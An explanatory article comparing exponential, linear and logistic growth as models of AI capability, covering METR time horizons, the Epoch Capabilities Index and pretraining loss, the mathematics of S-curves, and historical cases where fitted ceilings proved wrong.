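# Sigmoid versus exponential growth in AI capability

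## Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth, and how AI capability is measured

The debate over sigmoid versus exponential growth in AI capability concerns how long the present rise can last and what shape it will take as it ends. Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. A sigmoid, or S-curve, first accelerates, then slows and levels off. The two look much the same early on, so people who agree about every measurement to date can still disagree widely about the next few years.

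Much of the argument depends on one chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The figure rose 180-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. If that trend continued for two more years, models would be able to complete tasks of more than 400 hours, or over two months of full-time work. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart as closely as researchers do, looking for signs that the boom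 is slowing down or speeding up.

The usual reply is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* agrees, because every process eventually meets a physical or practical limit, but argues that this is little help in predicting the near future of AI. Sceptics do not always name a limit. When METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers only software tasks, that its standard is only a 50% success rate, and that nobody knows whether the curves will continue.

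Both sides can cite METR's newest results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding.

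### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

The clearest way to tell growth curves apart is by their rates of change. Let y be the quantity and dy/dt its growth per unit of time. In linear growth that rate is a constant:

dy/dt = c

A tap that adds ten litres a minute to a tank produces linear growth. In exponential growth the rate is proportional to the quantity already there:

dy/dt = ry

The solution is y = y0 e^(rt), where y0 is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r, whatever the starting value. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 70 years, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means only "very fast".

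METR's early estimate was that task length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January 2026 revision of the data, puts the later pace at about 10 times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The readings Lee lists for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply a doubling time between these two, roughly 4.6 months. That figure is uncertain because METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Using the low end gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, and using the high end gives 3.5 months.

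Logistic growth, the standard model of an S-curve, adds one factor to the exponential equation. An epidemic shows where the factor comes from. Suppose that an infection reaches a town of 10,000 people who all mix evenly, and that everyone who catches it stays infectious. At first each carrier passes it on to 0.2 people a day. Later, many of the people a carrier meets already have the infection, and those meetings add no new cases. If y people have it and K is the population of the town, the share still uninfected is 1 - y/K, and only that share of the meetings counts. Therefore

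dy/dt = ry(1 - y/K)

The factor in brackets is the damping term. While y is small it is close to 1 and the outbreak is very nearly exponential. As y approaches K it shrinks towards 0 and growth stops. With r at 0.2 a day, the town's outbreak runs like this:

| People infected so far | Share still uninfected | Growth rate per day | New cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 20% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 18% | 180 |
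| 5,000 | 50% | 10% | 500 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 2% | 180 |
| 9,900 | 1% | 0.2% | 20 |

The percentage growth rate falls from the first day, though at first too slightly to notice, but new cases per day keep rising until half the town is infected. This is the inflection point, where growth per unit of time stops rising and begins to fall. In a logistic curve it always comes at half of K, because growth per unit of time, ry(1 - y/K), is a parabola in y that equals zero at 0 and at K and so peaks midway between them. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes an epidemic as growing exponentially until most people are infected, which is slightly imprecise because the percentage rate has already halved by the time half of them are.

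The solution of the equation is the logistic curve:

y = K/(1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

K is the ceiling, the level the curve approaches and never passes. r is the early growth rate, which would persist if there were no ceiling, and it sets how steep the curve is. t0 is the midpoint, the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. Changing t0 shifts the whole curve earlier or later without altering its shape. If the town's outbreak begins with ten cases, t0 falls on about day 35. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three exact observations would determine all three parameters, but real observations contain noise. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the slowdown mirrors the take-off, and it is nearly straight near the midpoint.

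Researchers in many fields use sigmoid curves. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) mentions the spread of technologies, the cumulative cases of an epidemic, and populations that approach the most their environment can support. Sigmoids need not be logistic or symmetric. The Gompertz curve replaces the damping term with ln(K/y), which puts the inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling and makes the upper part long and slow. The Bass model, which marketing researchers devised for sales of new products, includes buyers who act on their own and buyers who imitate earlier ones. Its inflection point, if it has one, falls below half the ceiling. Even if a forecaster knew that growth had just passed its inflection point, the predicted ceiling would depend on the choice of curve. It would be 2 times the present level on a logistic curve and 2.7 times on a Gompertz curve.

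### Measures of AI capability

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike an epidemic, where y is a number of people. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of it has steps of equal size. People in the debate use a few proxies instead, four of which come up repeatedly.

Benchmark accuracy is the oldest and simplest measure of AI capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and accuracy is the share that a model gets right. The usable range is often narrower than 0% to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that blind guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below full marks. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer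 tells them apart. For example, Ho and colleagues expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on an older test called WinoGrande, although o3 is clearly more capable. Both are reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

METR's chart plots the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled people attempt each task, and for most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on the horizontal axis, so the curve slopes down from near-certain success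 on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. Using a logistic curve here implies nothing about whether time horizons themselves grow logistically over the years. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is shorter.

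The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, infers the score from a statistical model like those that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In the version that Epoch AI publishes, a model of capability C should score

1/(1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The slope governs how quickly scores climb around that point: going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on one test, ARC-AGI, and about 35 on another, WeirdML. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a together from all the available results and then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.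 The numbers mean nothing in isolation. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on one chart can be an exponential on the other.

Pretraining loss measures a model at an earlier stage, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The loss is the model's average error on text it did not train on. To calculate it, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that really came next, then averages the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes this quantity, which he calls log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, as a common yardstick for AI developers.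 According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models on text from the company's internal codebase. The measure leaves out everything that later training adds, including the gains from reasoning. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complains that it therefore misses at least half the picture, and that companies are hard to compare because their data and their ways of splitting text into tokens differ.

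These measures differ in whether they have a limit. Accuracy has both a lower and an upper limit, so if models keep improving, a chart of accuracy on any one benchmark must flatten because of the test's upper limit. Loss has only a lower limit, the irreducible loss, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody knows its exact value. The time horizon and the ECI have no maximum by definition, but measuring them requires hard enough tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its November update added much longer ones. The ECI is calculated from benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, so when models all score near the top of every benchmark, there is little evidence of which is better.

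### Three claims about the end of growth

People who say that all exponentials become sigmoids may mean that growth in AI capability will end some day, that it is slowing now, or that it will end before AI reaches some level that matters, such as the ability to do most office work or to do AI research without human help. These claims need different evidence, and people can easily argue for one and conclude another.

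The only certainty is that growth will end some day, because chips, electricity and money are finite and no quantity that depends on them can double forever. The trend could flatten into an S-curve, but it could also stop abruptly or peak and then decline.

Whether growth is slowing now can be measured, but the answer depends on whether growth means the percentage rate or the absolute increase. When the infection in the imaginary town has reached 1,000 people, its percentage growth rate has dropped by a tenth since the start, while the number of new cases per day has risen ninety-fold. An observer could truthfully report either a slowdown or an acceleration. For AI, the answer also depends on how capability is measured, because the same series of models can produce a flattening curve in accuracy and a straight line on the ECI.

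The claim that growth will end below a level that matters is the one with practical consequences, and supporting it requires estimates of both the ceiling and that level on the same scale. If the town's hospital has 200 beds, knowing that the epidemic cannot infect more than 10,000 people does not show that the hospital will have enough. Proof of a slowdown would not settle the matter either, because growth can slow for years and still pass the level. A trend with no sign of slowing can also stop short of it if the money runs out. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* places the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach such a level. They need either an explicit model of what drives progress or a reason to expect the trend to break so soon. That seems fair, though people who say that AI will reach the level by a given date should also give a reason.

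The required level is often as uncertain as the ceiling. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and the definition of the ECI does not specify what score would be enough.

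## Why the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line

A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint because its slope peaks there. Any smooth quantity changes very little near its peak, so the curve climbs at an almost constant rate for some time before and after the midpoint.

### The expansion around the midpoint

It helps to get rid of the units first. Let p = y/K, the share of the ceiling reached so far, and let u = r(t - t0), the time since the midpoint multiplied by the early growth rate. Every logistic curve then becomes the same curve:

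p = 1/(1 + e^(-u))

At the midpoint, u is 0 and p is one half. In the imaginary town, where r was 0.2 a day, one unit of u lasts five days.

In these units the logistic equation gives the slope as

dp/du = p(1 - p)

As with new cases in the town, the slope peaks at half the ceiling, where it is 1/4. Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Algebrica's *Sigmoid Function*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, derives it with the product rule:

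d²p/du² = p(1 - p)(1 - 2p)

The last factor is positive below half the ceiling, where growth speeds up, zero at half the ceiling, and negative above it, where growth slows down.

A Taylor series uses these quantities to approximate the curve near the midpoint. It starts from the value there, adds the slope times u, then half the curvature times u squared, then a sixth of the next rate of change times u cubed, and so on. The value is 1/2 and the slope adds u/4. The squared term vanishes because the curvature is zero. The rate of change of the curvature is p(1 - p)(1 - 6p(1 - p)), which is -1/8 at the midpoint, and a sixth of that gives -u^3/48. *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions in Genetic Network* (2025), a paper on models of how genes switch one another on and off, carries the series one term further:

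p = 1/2 + u/4 - u^3/48 + u^5/480 - ...

The first two terms give the tangent line at the midpoint, and the remaining terms are that line's error. Only odd powers of u appear because the curve is symmetric about its midpoint, as far above one half at u as it is below one half at -u. A squared term would break this symmetry by shifting both sides in the same direction.

| u | True share of the ceiling | Straight line, 1/2 + u/4 | Error as a share of the true gain since the midpoint |
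|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.625 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.875 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.250 | 66% |

The error before the midpoint is the same size but has the opposite sign. At u = -1, the curve is at 0.269 and the line is at 0.250. By u = 2, the line has reached the ceiling, while the curve is still 12% below it and its slope has fallen to 0.105, less than half its peak.

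The percentages in the last column are roughly u^2/12, so they start out tiny and quadruple whenever the time since the midpoint doubles. At most points on a curve, the series has a squared term, which makes the tangent fail much sooner. A tangent to a pure exponential misses 42% of the gain after one unit of u, compared with 8% for the tangent at the S-curve's midpoint. Adding more terms helps only when u is between about -3.1 and 3.1, where the series converges. According to the paper on gene models, convergence does not make the straight line accurate over that whole range.

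Other S-curves also look straight near the middle, because every smooth sigmoid has an inflection point where the curvature is zero. *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (2011) obtains the same result for the cumulative normal distribution as for the logistic curve, with the squared term vanishing and the error of the straight line growing with the cube of the distance from the inflection point. The length and height of the straight stretch vary between curves. On a Gompertz curve, it is at around 37% of the ceiling.

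### The length of the straight stretch

The length of the straight stretch depends on how much error one tolerates. If it runs from u = -1 to u = 1, where the error is 8% at each end, the curve climbs from 27% to 73% of the ceiling, nearly half of its rise. This takes a time of 2/r. The early doubling time is ln 2 / r, so the stretch lasts 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9, early doubling times. In the town, that is ten days, during which the number of people infected rises from about 2,700 to 7,300.

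The middle can also be defined as the period from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, a range often used in studies of how technologies spread. On a logistic curve, this period lasts 6.3 early doubling times, but the slope at both ends is only 36% of its peak.

This calculation applies to AI only if the time horizon follows a logistic curve, which nobody has established. If it does, an early doubling time of seven months would make the nearly straight stretch last about 20 months. METR (2026) rounds to seven months from 196 days, and the unrounded figure shortens the stretch to just under 19 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) prefers the faster trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days (95% confidence interval 107 to 161). The stretch would then last just over a year, or 10 to 15 months across the interval.

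These are probably upper estimates, because they use the measured doubling time, which is longer than the early doubling time if growth has already begun to slow. They also don't indicate when the stretch begins. Still, a process this fast could go from about a quarter to about three quarters of its final level within two years, during which METR might measure only a few record-setting models.

### The same curve on a logarithmic axis

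The slope of a chart with a logarithmic axis measures relative change, as *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* explains in its account of epidemic charts. For a logistic curve this slope is dy/dt divided by y, or

r(1 - y/K)

The percentage growth rate starts close to r, halves by the midpoint, and keeps falling. On a logarithmic chart, the S-curve therefore appears as a line that bends downward and eventually goes flat.

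The two charts differ most in the middle, where the logarithmic chart bends most sharply and the plain chart is almost straight, with no bend at all at the midpoint. Between u = -1 and u = 1, the slope on a plain axis rises from 79% of its peak to 100% and returns to 79%. On a logarithmic axis, it falls from 73% of r to 27%, a factor of 2.7. If the early doubling time was seven months, the growth rate corresponds to a doubling time of about 10 months at u = -1, 14 at the midpoint and 26 at u = 1.

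A practical test is to plot the same data on a linear axis and a logarithmic one. Data from the middle of a logistic curve look straight on the linear axis and bend downward on the logarithmic one. Exponential growth curves upward on the linear axis and is straight on the logarithmic one, and the early part of a logistic curve looks nearly the same. Well past the midpoint of a logistic curve, the line bends downward on both axes.

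World population is a good example. Boucher (2018), in *The World’s Population Hasn’t Grown Exponentially for at Least Half a Century*, fitted a straight line to United Nations figures for 1961 to 2016 and obtained an R² of 0.9992, where 1 is a perfect fit. He suspected an artefact of the method, so he repeated the fit for each region. The R² for Sub-Saharan Africa was only 0.964, and its figures lay above the line at both ends and below it in between, as they would under exponential growth. The R² for Russia was 0.632. He then plotted the world's percentage growth rate, which would be constant under exponential growth, and found that it had fallen from over 2.0% a year to below 1.2%.

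Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) reports that the world took 12 to 13 years to add each of its fifth, sixth and seventh billion people. Equal additions to a growing total are smaller and smaller percentage increases: the fifth billion was an increase of 25% and the seventh 17%. The percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the number of people added showed no slowdown until much later. The UN projections on the same page put the tenth billion 21 years after the ninth, with a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, which uses a later set of UN estimates, also projects an eventual decline. A logistic curve never turns downward, so a quantity that grows like the middle of one may not follow the rest of it.

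The logarithmic half of the test also requires scores to be measured from a true zero. On a four-option benchmark, guessing earns 25%. If a model's score above that level doubles from 5 points to 10 and then to 20, its raw score rises from 30% to 35% to 45%, so its percentage growth appears to increase even though the doubling is regular. Subtracting the 25 points before using a logarithmic axis corrects this. The plain axis needs no correction, because adding a constant to every reading does not bend a straight line.

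### What a straight line cannot prove

Data that form a straight line on a linear scale may come from linear growth, the middle of a sigmoid, or a stretch of an exponential too short to show its curve. The forecast depends heavily on which it is. Suppose a measure has risen from 27 to 73 in 20 months. After another 20 months it will be at 119 if growth is linear, 95 if the first 20 months were the middle of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, and about 197 if growth is exponential.

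The exponential is the easiest to rule out. Its value halfway through the record would have been 44, compared with 50 for the other two, and that difference would be visible unless the measurements were off by several points. Linear growth and the middle of a logistic curve are much harder to separate. Between 27% and 73%, the logistic curve deviates from its best-fitting straight line by no more than about 0.7% of the ceiling, and few measurements are that precise. The logarithmic chart does not help separate them, because linear growth also bends downward on it.

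A high R² for a straight-line fit is weak evidence that growth is linear. A straight line fitted to a perfect logistic curve over that stretch has an R² of 0.9996, and the R² is still about 0.995 from 12% to 88% of the curve's ceiling, where the ends are plainly curved. For a single doubling of a pure exponential, it is about 0.992. World population more than doubled in Boucher's period, so his R² of 0.9992 is evidence against exponential growth, but it doesn't distinguish linear growth from the middle of an S-curve. Even someone who knows that the curve is a sigmoid may be unable to recover it at this stage. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier simulated noisy points from a known S-curve, and the best fit in the linear phase was still wrong with more than 40 points.

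The same ambiguity turns up in arguments about AI benchmarks. Early in 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, presented charts of four tests as evidence of exponential improvement. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* examines each chart in turn. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores ran from about 12% to 94%, and the post argues that a straight line would fit them at least as well as Mollick's exponential, and a logistic curve better than either. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, a straight line seemed to fit the nine scores about as well as the exponential. GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts, gave Mollick his strongest evidence, because an exponential fitted its scores very closely. But there were only five scores, and almost any smoothly accelerating curve would have fitted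 them as closely. The exponential would also pass the maximum score of 100% within weeks.

The post judges the alternative curves largely by eye, so its preference for a logistic curve on three of the tests is not much better supported than Mollick's preference for an exponential. The post is right to object to fitting an exponential to percentages, but this does not show that AI itself is levelling off, because the flattening may come only from the tests' upper limit. A straight chart is also not enough to show that AI is now in the linear part of a sigmoid.

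### How the turn looks from inside the curve

A hypothetical company sells broadband in a region of 100,000 households, all of which will eventually sign up. Its subscriptions follow a logistic curve with a growth rate r of 0.5 per year, and the midpoint comes at the end of year 4.

| End of year | Households connected | Added during the year | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,200 | 6,300 | 53% |
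| 2 | 26,900 | 8,700 | 47% |
| 3 | 37,800 | 10,900 | 40% |
| 4 | 50,000 | 12,200 | 32% |
| 5 | 62,200 | 12,200 | 24% |
| 6 | 73,100 | 10,900 | 17% |
| 7 | 81,800 | 8,700 | 12% |
| 8 | 88,100 | 6,300 | 8% |

A manager who judges by yearly gains will not notice the turn. The company adds 12,200 households in the year before it and the same number in the year after, with 10,900 in each of the years on either side. These four years look like steady progress, although growth was accelerating in the first two and slowing in the last two. Yearly gains first drop in year 6, and by the end of that year 73% of the region has a connection. Percentage growth has been falling all along, but a manager who mentioned this in year 4, the best year so far, would probably have struggled to convince anyone to worry.

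The simplest forecast, that next year will add as many households as this year, is too low before the turn, exactly right at the turn, and too high after it. A manager who adopted it at the end of year 4 would be right about year 5 and then overestimate every year that followed. People seem to find such forecasts natural. Psychologists use the term exponential growth bias for the tendency to treat exponential growth as linear when estimating it by intuition, and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* traces research on this tendency back to the 1970s. Someone with this bias may expect steady gains as readily in the exponential phase, when gains are about to rise, as near the midpoint, when that expectation is correct.

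Switching to a logarithmic axis corrects one mistake but can cause another. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 95 students in Vilnius saw charts of invented COVID-19 figures for three countries, drawn on either a plain or a logarithmic axis. When asked which of the other two countries' outbreaks the Czech one would come to resemble, 96% of those with the logarithmic chart answered correctly, against 60% of those with the plain one. But only 42% of those with the logarithmic chart correctly identified in which of two periods Spain's daily cases had risen more, against 95% of those with the plain one. Many had read equal distances on the logarithmic axis as equal numbers of cases. A manager who made that mistake with the broadband company's logarithmic chart would see the line flattening in year 4 and conclude that fewer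 households were joining, when in fact more joined that year than ever before.

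## Why early data do not reveal where growth will stop

The broadband company's region had 100,000 households. A forecaster who did not know that figure would have to estimate the ceiling from subscription numbers alone, and the ceiling has almost no effect on those numbers in the early years.

### The gap between a logistic curve and an exponential

A logistic curve starts out very close to the exponential K e^(r(t - t0)). Dividing the curve by this exponential gives

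1/(1 + e^(r(t - t0))) = 1 - y/K

The logistic curve lies below its exponential continuation by the fraction y/K, where y is the current level and K is the ceiling. The gap is 1% when growth has reached a hundredth of the ceiling, 10% at a tenth, and 50% at the midpoint.

Suppose the infection from the imaginary town of 10,000 also reaches a city of 100,000. Both outbreaks begin with ten cases and have an r of 0.2 a day.

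| Day | Cases in the town | Cases in the city | Cases with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| 20 | 518 | 543 | 546 |
| 30 | 2,877 | 3,878 | 4,034 |
| 35 | 5,233 | 9,883 | 10,966 |
| 40 | 7,490 | 22,966 | 29,810 |

On day 20 the town has only 5% fewer cases than the city, although its outbreak will end at a tenth of the size.

Measurement errors are often much larger than 5%. A reading that could be off by a factor of two cannot distinguish the logistic curve from the exponential until the midpoint, where the two differ by that factor. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is even less certain, at 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

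The comparison also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because the forecaster has to estimate r from the same data. As the logistic curve rises from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, an exponential with a slightly lower growth rate stays within 3% of it. By a rough calculation, if each reading could be off by a factor of two, detecting such a slight bend would take thousands of readings, and their errors would have to be independent. If testing for the infection gradually becomes more thorough, for example, that could hide the bend no matter how many readings there are.

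In a 1925 address, the statistician Udny Yule remarked that early logistic growth is hard to tell from growth in geometric progression (reprinted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*). *Sigmoids behaving badly*, by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Rei England, cites a more precise result for one model of sigmoid growth. Early data are sensitive to the growth rate and almost insensitive to the ceiling. Past the inflection point, the data become informative about the ceiling but not the growth rate.

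### Ceilings that perfect data would not reveal

Three exact readings would determine a logistic curve, but only for someone who already knew that the curve was logistic. That is a strong assumption, because it means that damping begins at once and increases in proportion to y. Sandberg and colleagues replace 1 - y/K with a general damping term, which starts at 1 and may fall to 0 in many different ways. One of their examples is

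min(1, 2 - 2y/K)

This term stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. Growth is purely exponential until then, so curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical while y is below 0.5. Even infinitely many exact measurements in that range could not distinguish them.

Delayed damping is plausible. In the 1845 passages that Shulman translates, Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who named the logistic curve, assumed that population grows geometrically until good land becomes hard to find, and that growth slows only after that. New products may follow a similar pattern if their first buyers are enthusiasts, because those sales provide little evidence of how more cautious people will respond.

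Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population split into a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). In one version, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and people became infectious after a day. In the other, only 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group were immune, but people in the large group took ten days to become infectious. Total cases were indistinguishable for about 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any forecast based on total cases in that period would have had to be the same for both.

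### Fitting experiments with a known answer

Simulated data allow a fitted ceiling to be compared with the true one. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0. He generated 16 points at random times between -5 and an end time that he varied, added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling.

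| Data end at time | Share of the ceiling reached | Fitted ceiling (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 12% | The software found no answer |
| 0 | 50% | The software found no answer |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even when the data covered 88% of the rise, the fitted ceiling could be 70% too high. Generating more points narrowed the ranges but did not correct the failed fits. This was an easy test, because Cook fitted the correct type of curve.

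The failures were partly due to the software. A reader commented under Cook's post that a Bayesian fit, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it, always gives an estimate. With 10,000 points from the early stretch, the reader's fit gave a 90% probability that the growth rate was between 0.91 and 1.01. But the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits early data about equally well.

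Sandberg and colleagues got more encouraging results from a similar experiment, but much of the apparent accuracy probably came from their starting assumption. They took five points before the midpoint of the same curve, with errors of the same size, and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The true values of the first three points were smaller than the typical error. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, which they present as evidence that outside knowledge of the growth rate helps. But they assumed from the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is 1, the correct answer.

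### A midpoint of about now and a ceiling of about double

According to Sandberg and colleagues, fits to an unfinished sigmoid typically wrongly place the inflection point close to the present, and early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. When the researchers refitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as cases accumulated, the estimated inflection date kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real inflection point arrived, on about day 20.

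Early data do not reveal where growth will stop, probably because accelerating growth rules out a midpoint in the distant past but not one in the future, and all curves with later midpoints look much the same so far. If the last few readings are a little low by chance, they look like the start of the slowdown, and the best fit puts the midpoint near the end of the data. On a logistic curve, a midpoint today means a ceiling of exactly twice today's level. If the last few readings are a little high instead, the fitted ceiling may grow without limit, and a forecaster will probably discard the result.

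A famous US population forecast fits this pattern closely. In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University published a logistic curve fitted to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with the next three censuses. The fitted ceiling was 197 million, 2.1 times the 92 million people counted in 1910, and the formula implies a midpoint in 1914.

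The forecast did well at first. It was 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. Pearl and colleagues then refitted the curve to include the new censuses, which lowered the estimated ceiling to 184 million. The U.S. population was 341.8 million in 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population*, and only about 2 million of those people lived in Alaska and Hawaii, which the curve left out. Thirty more years of data had moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and two decades of accurate forecasts did not show that the ceiling was right.

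Pearl and Reed warned in their 1920 paper, in a passage Shulman reprints, that fitting a curve to data cannot by itself demonstrate the law that produced the data. They also expected the curve to hold only if the conditions of growth did not change seriously, which nobody could check in advance.

Pearl also fitted a logistic curve to world population. Time's *Flattened Population* reported a ceiling of 2.6 billion when there were about 2.1 billion people, and there are now more than 8 billion. According to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, world population passed each of the limits that Pearl and others predicted. More than 30 years after Pearl, von Foerster and colleagues made the opposite mistake. They fitted a curve with no ceiling and ever-shorter doubling times to two thousand years of estimates, and predicted that population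 would become infinite at a finite date. Its percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s.

### Slowdowns forecast too early

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted many sigmoid forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By the time they wrote, the number of cases was at least ten times as high. Sigmoids had fitted the Chinese outbreaks well, but only once the whole curve was available. Part of the error in the worldwide forecast came from second and third waves, which a single S-curve cannot represent.

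*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model that included the effect of lockdowns to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020, when growth was already slowing. The slowdown was compatible with two outcomes. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that growth would continue at a slower exponential rate. Cases peaked on about 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the 26% was wrong. Even three weeks after the peak, the date when confirmed active cases would drop below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

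Official projections of solar power underestimated its growth for much longer. In 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected the world to have 294 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2030. The world had passed that level by 2016, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the agency's main scenario that year had yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035.

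The IEA explained its caution in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Yearly additions had grown by 27% a year for five years and reached 97 GW in 2017. At that pace they would exceed 2,100 GW in 2030, far more than governments' policies called for, and the agency warned that without stronger policies the market might stagnate or decline. Additions in 2025 were 664 GW, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established*, close to the 656 GW that 27% annual growth from 2017 would have produced. The match is partly luck, because annual growth varied from 85% in 2023 to 12% in 2025.

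The IEA's figures are scenarios based on government policy, so they are evidence of excessive caution rather than of a fault in curve fitting. Still, Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* points out that each edition raised its starting point to match the latest installations and then held yearly additions roughly constant. Three researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, describe a review of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those of solar power were much too low. In the 2022 edition's net-zero scenario, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040, a level the industry passed in 2025.

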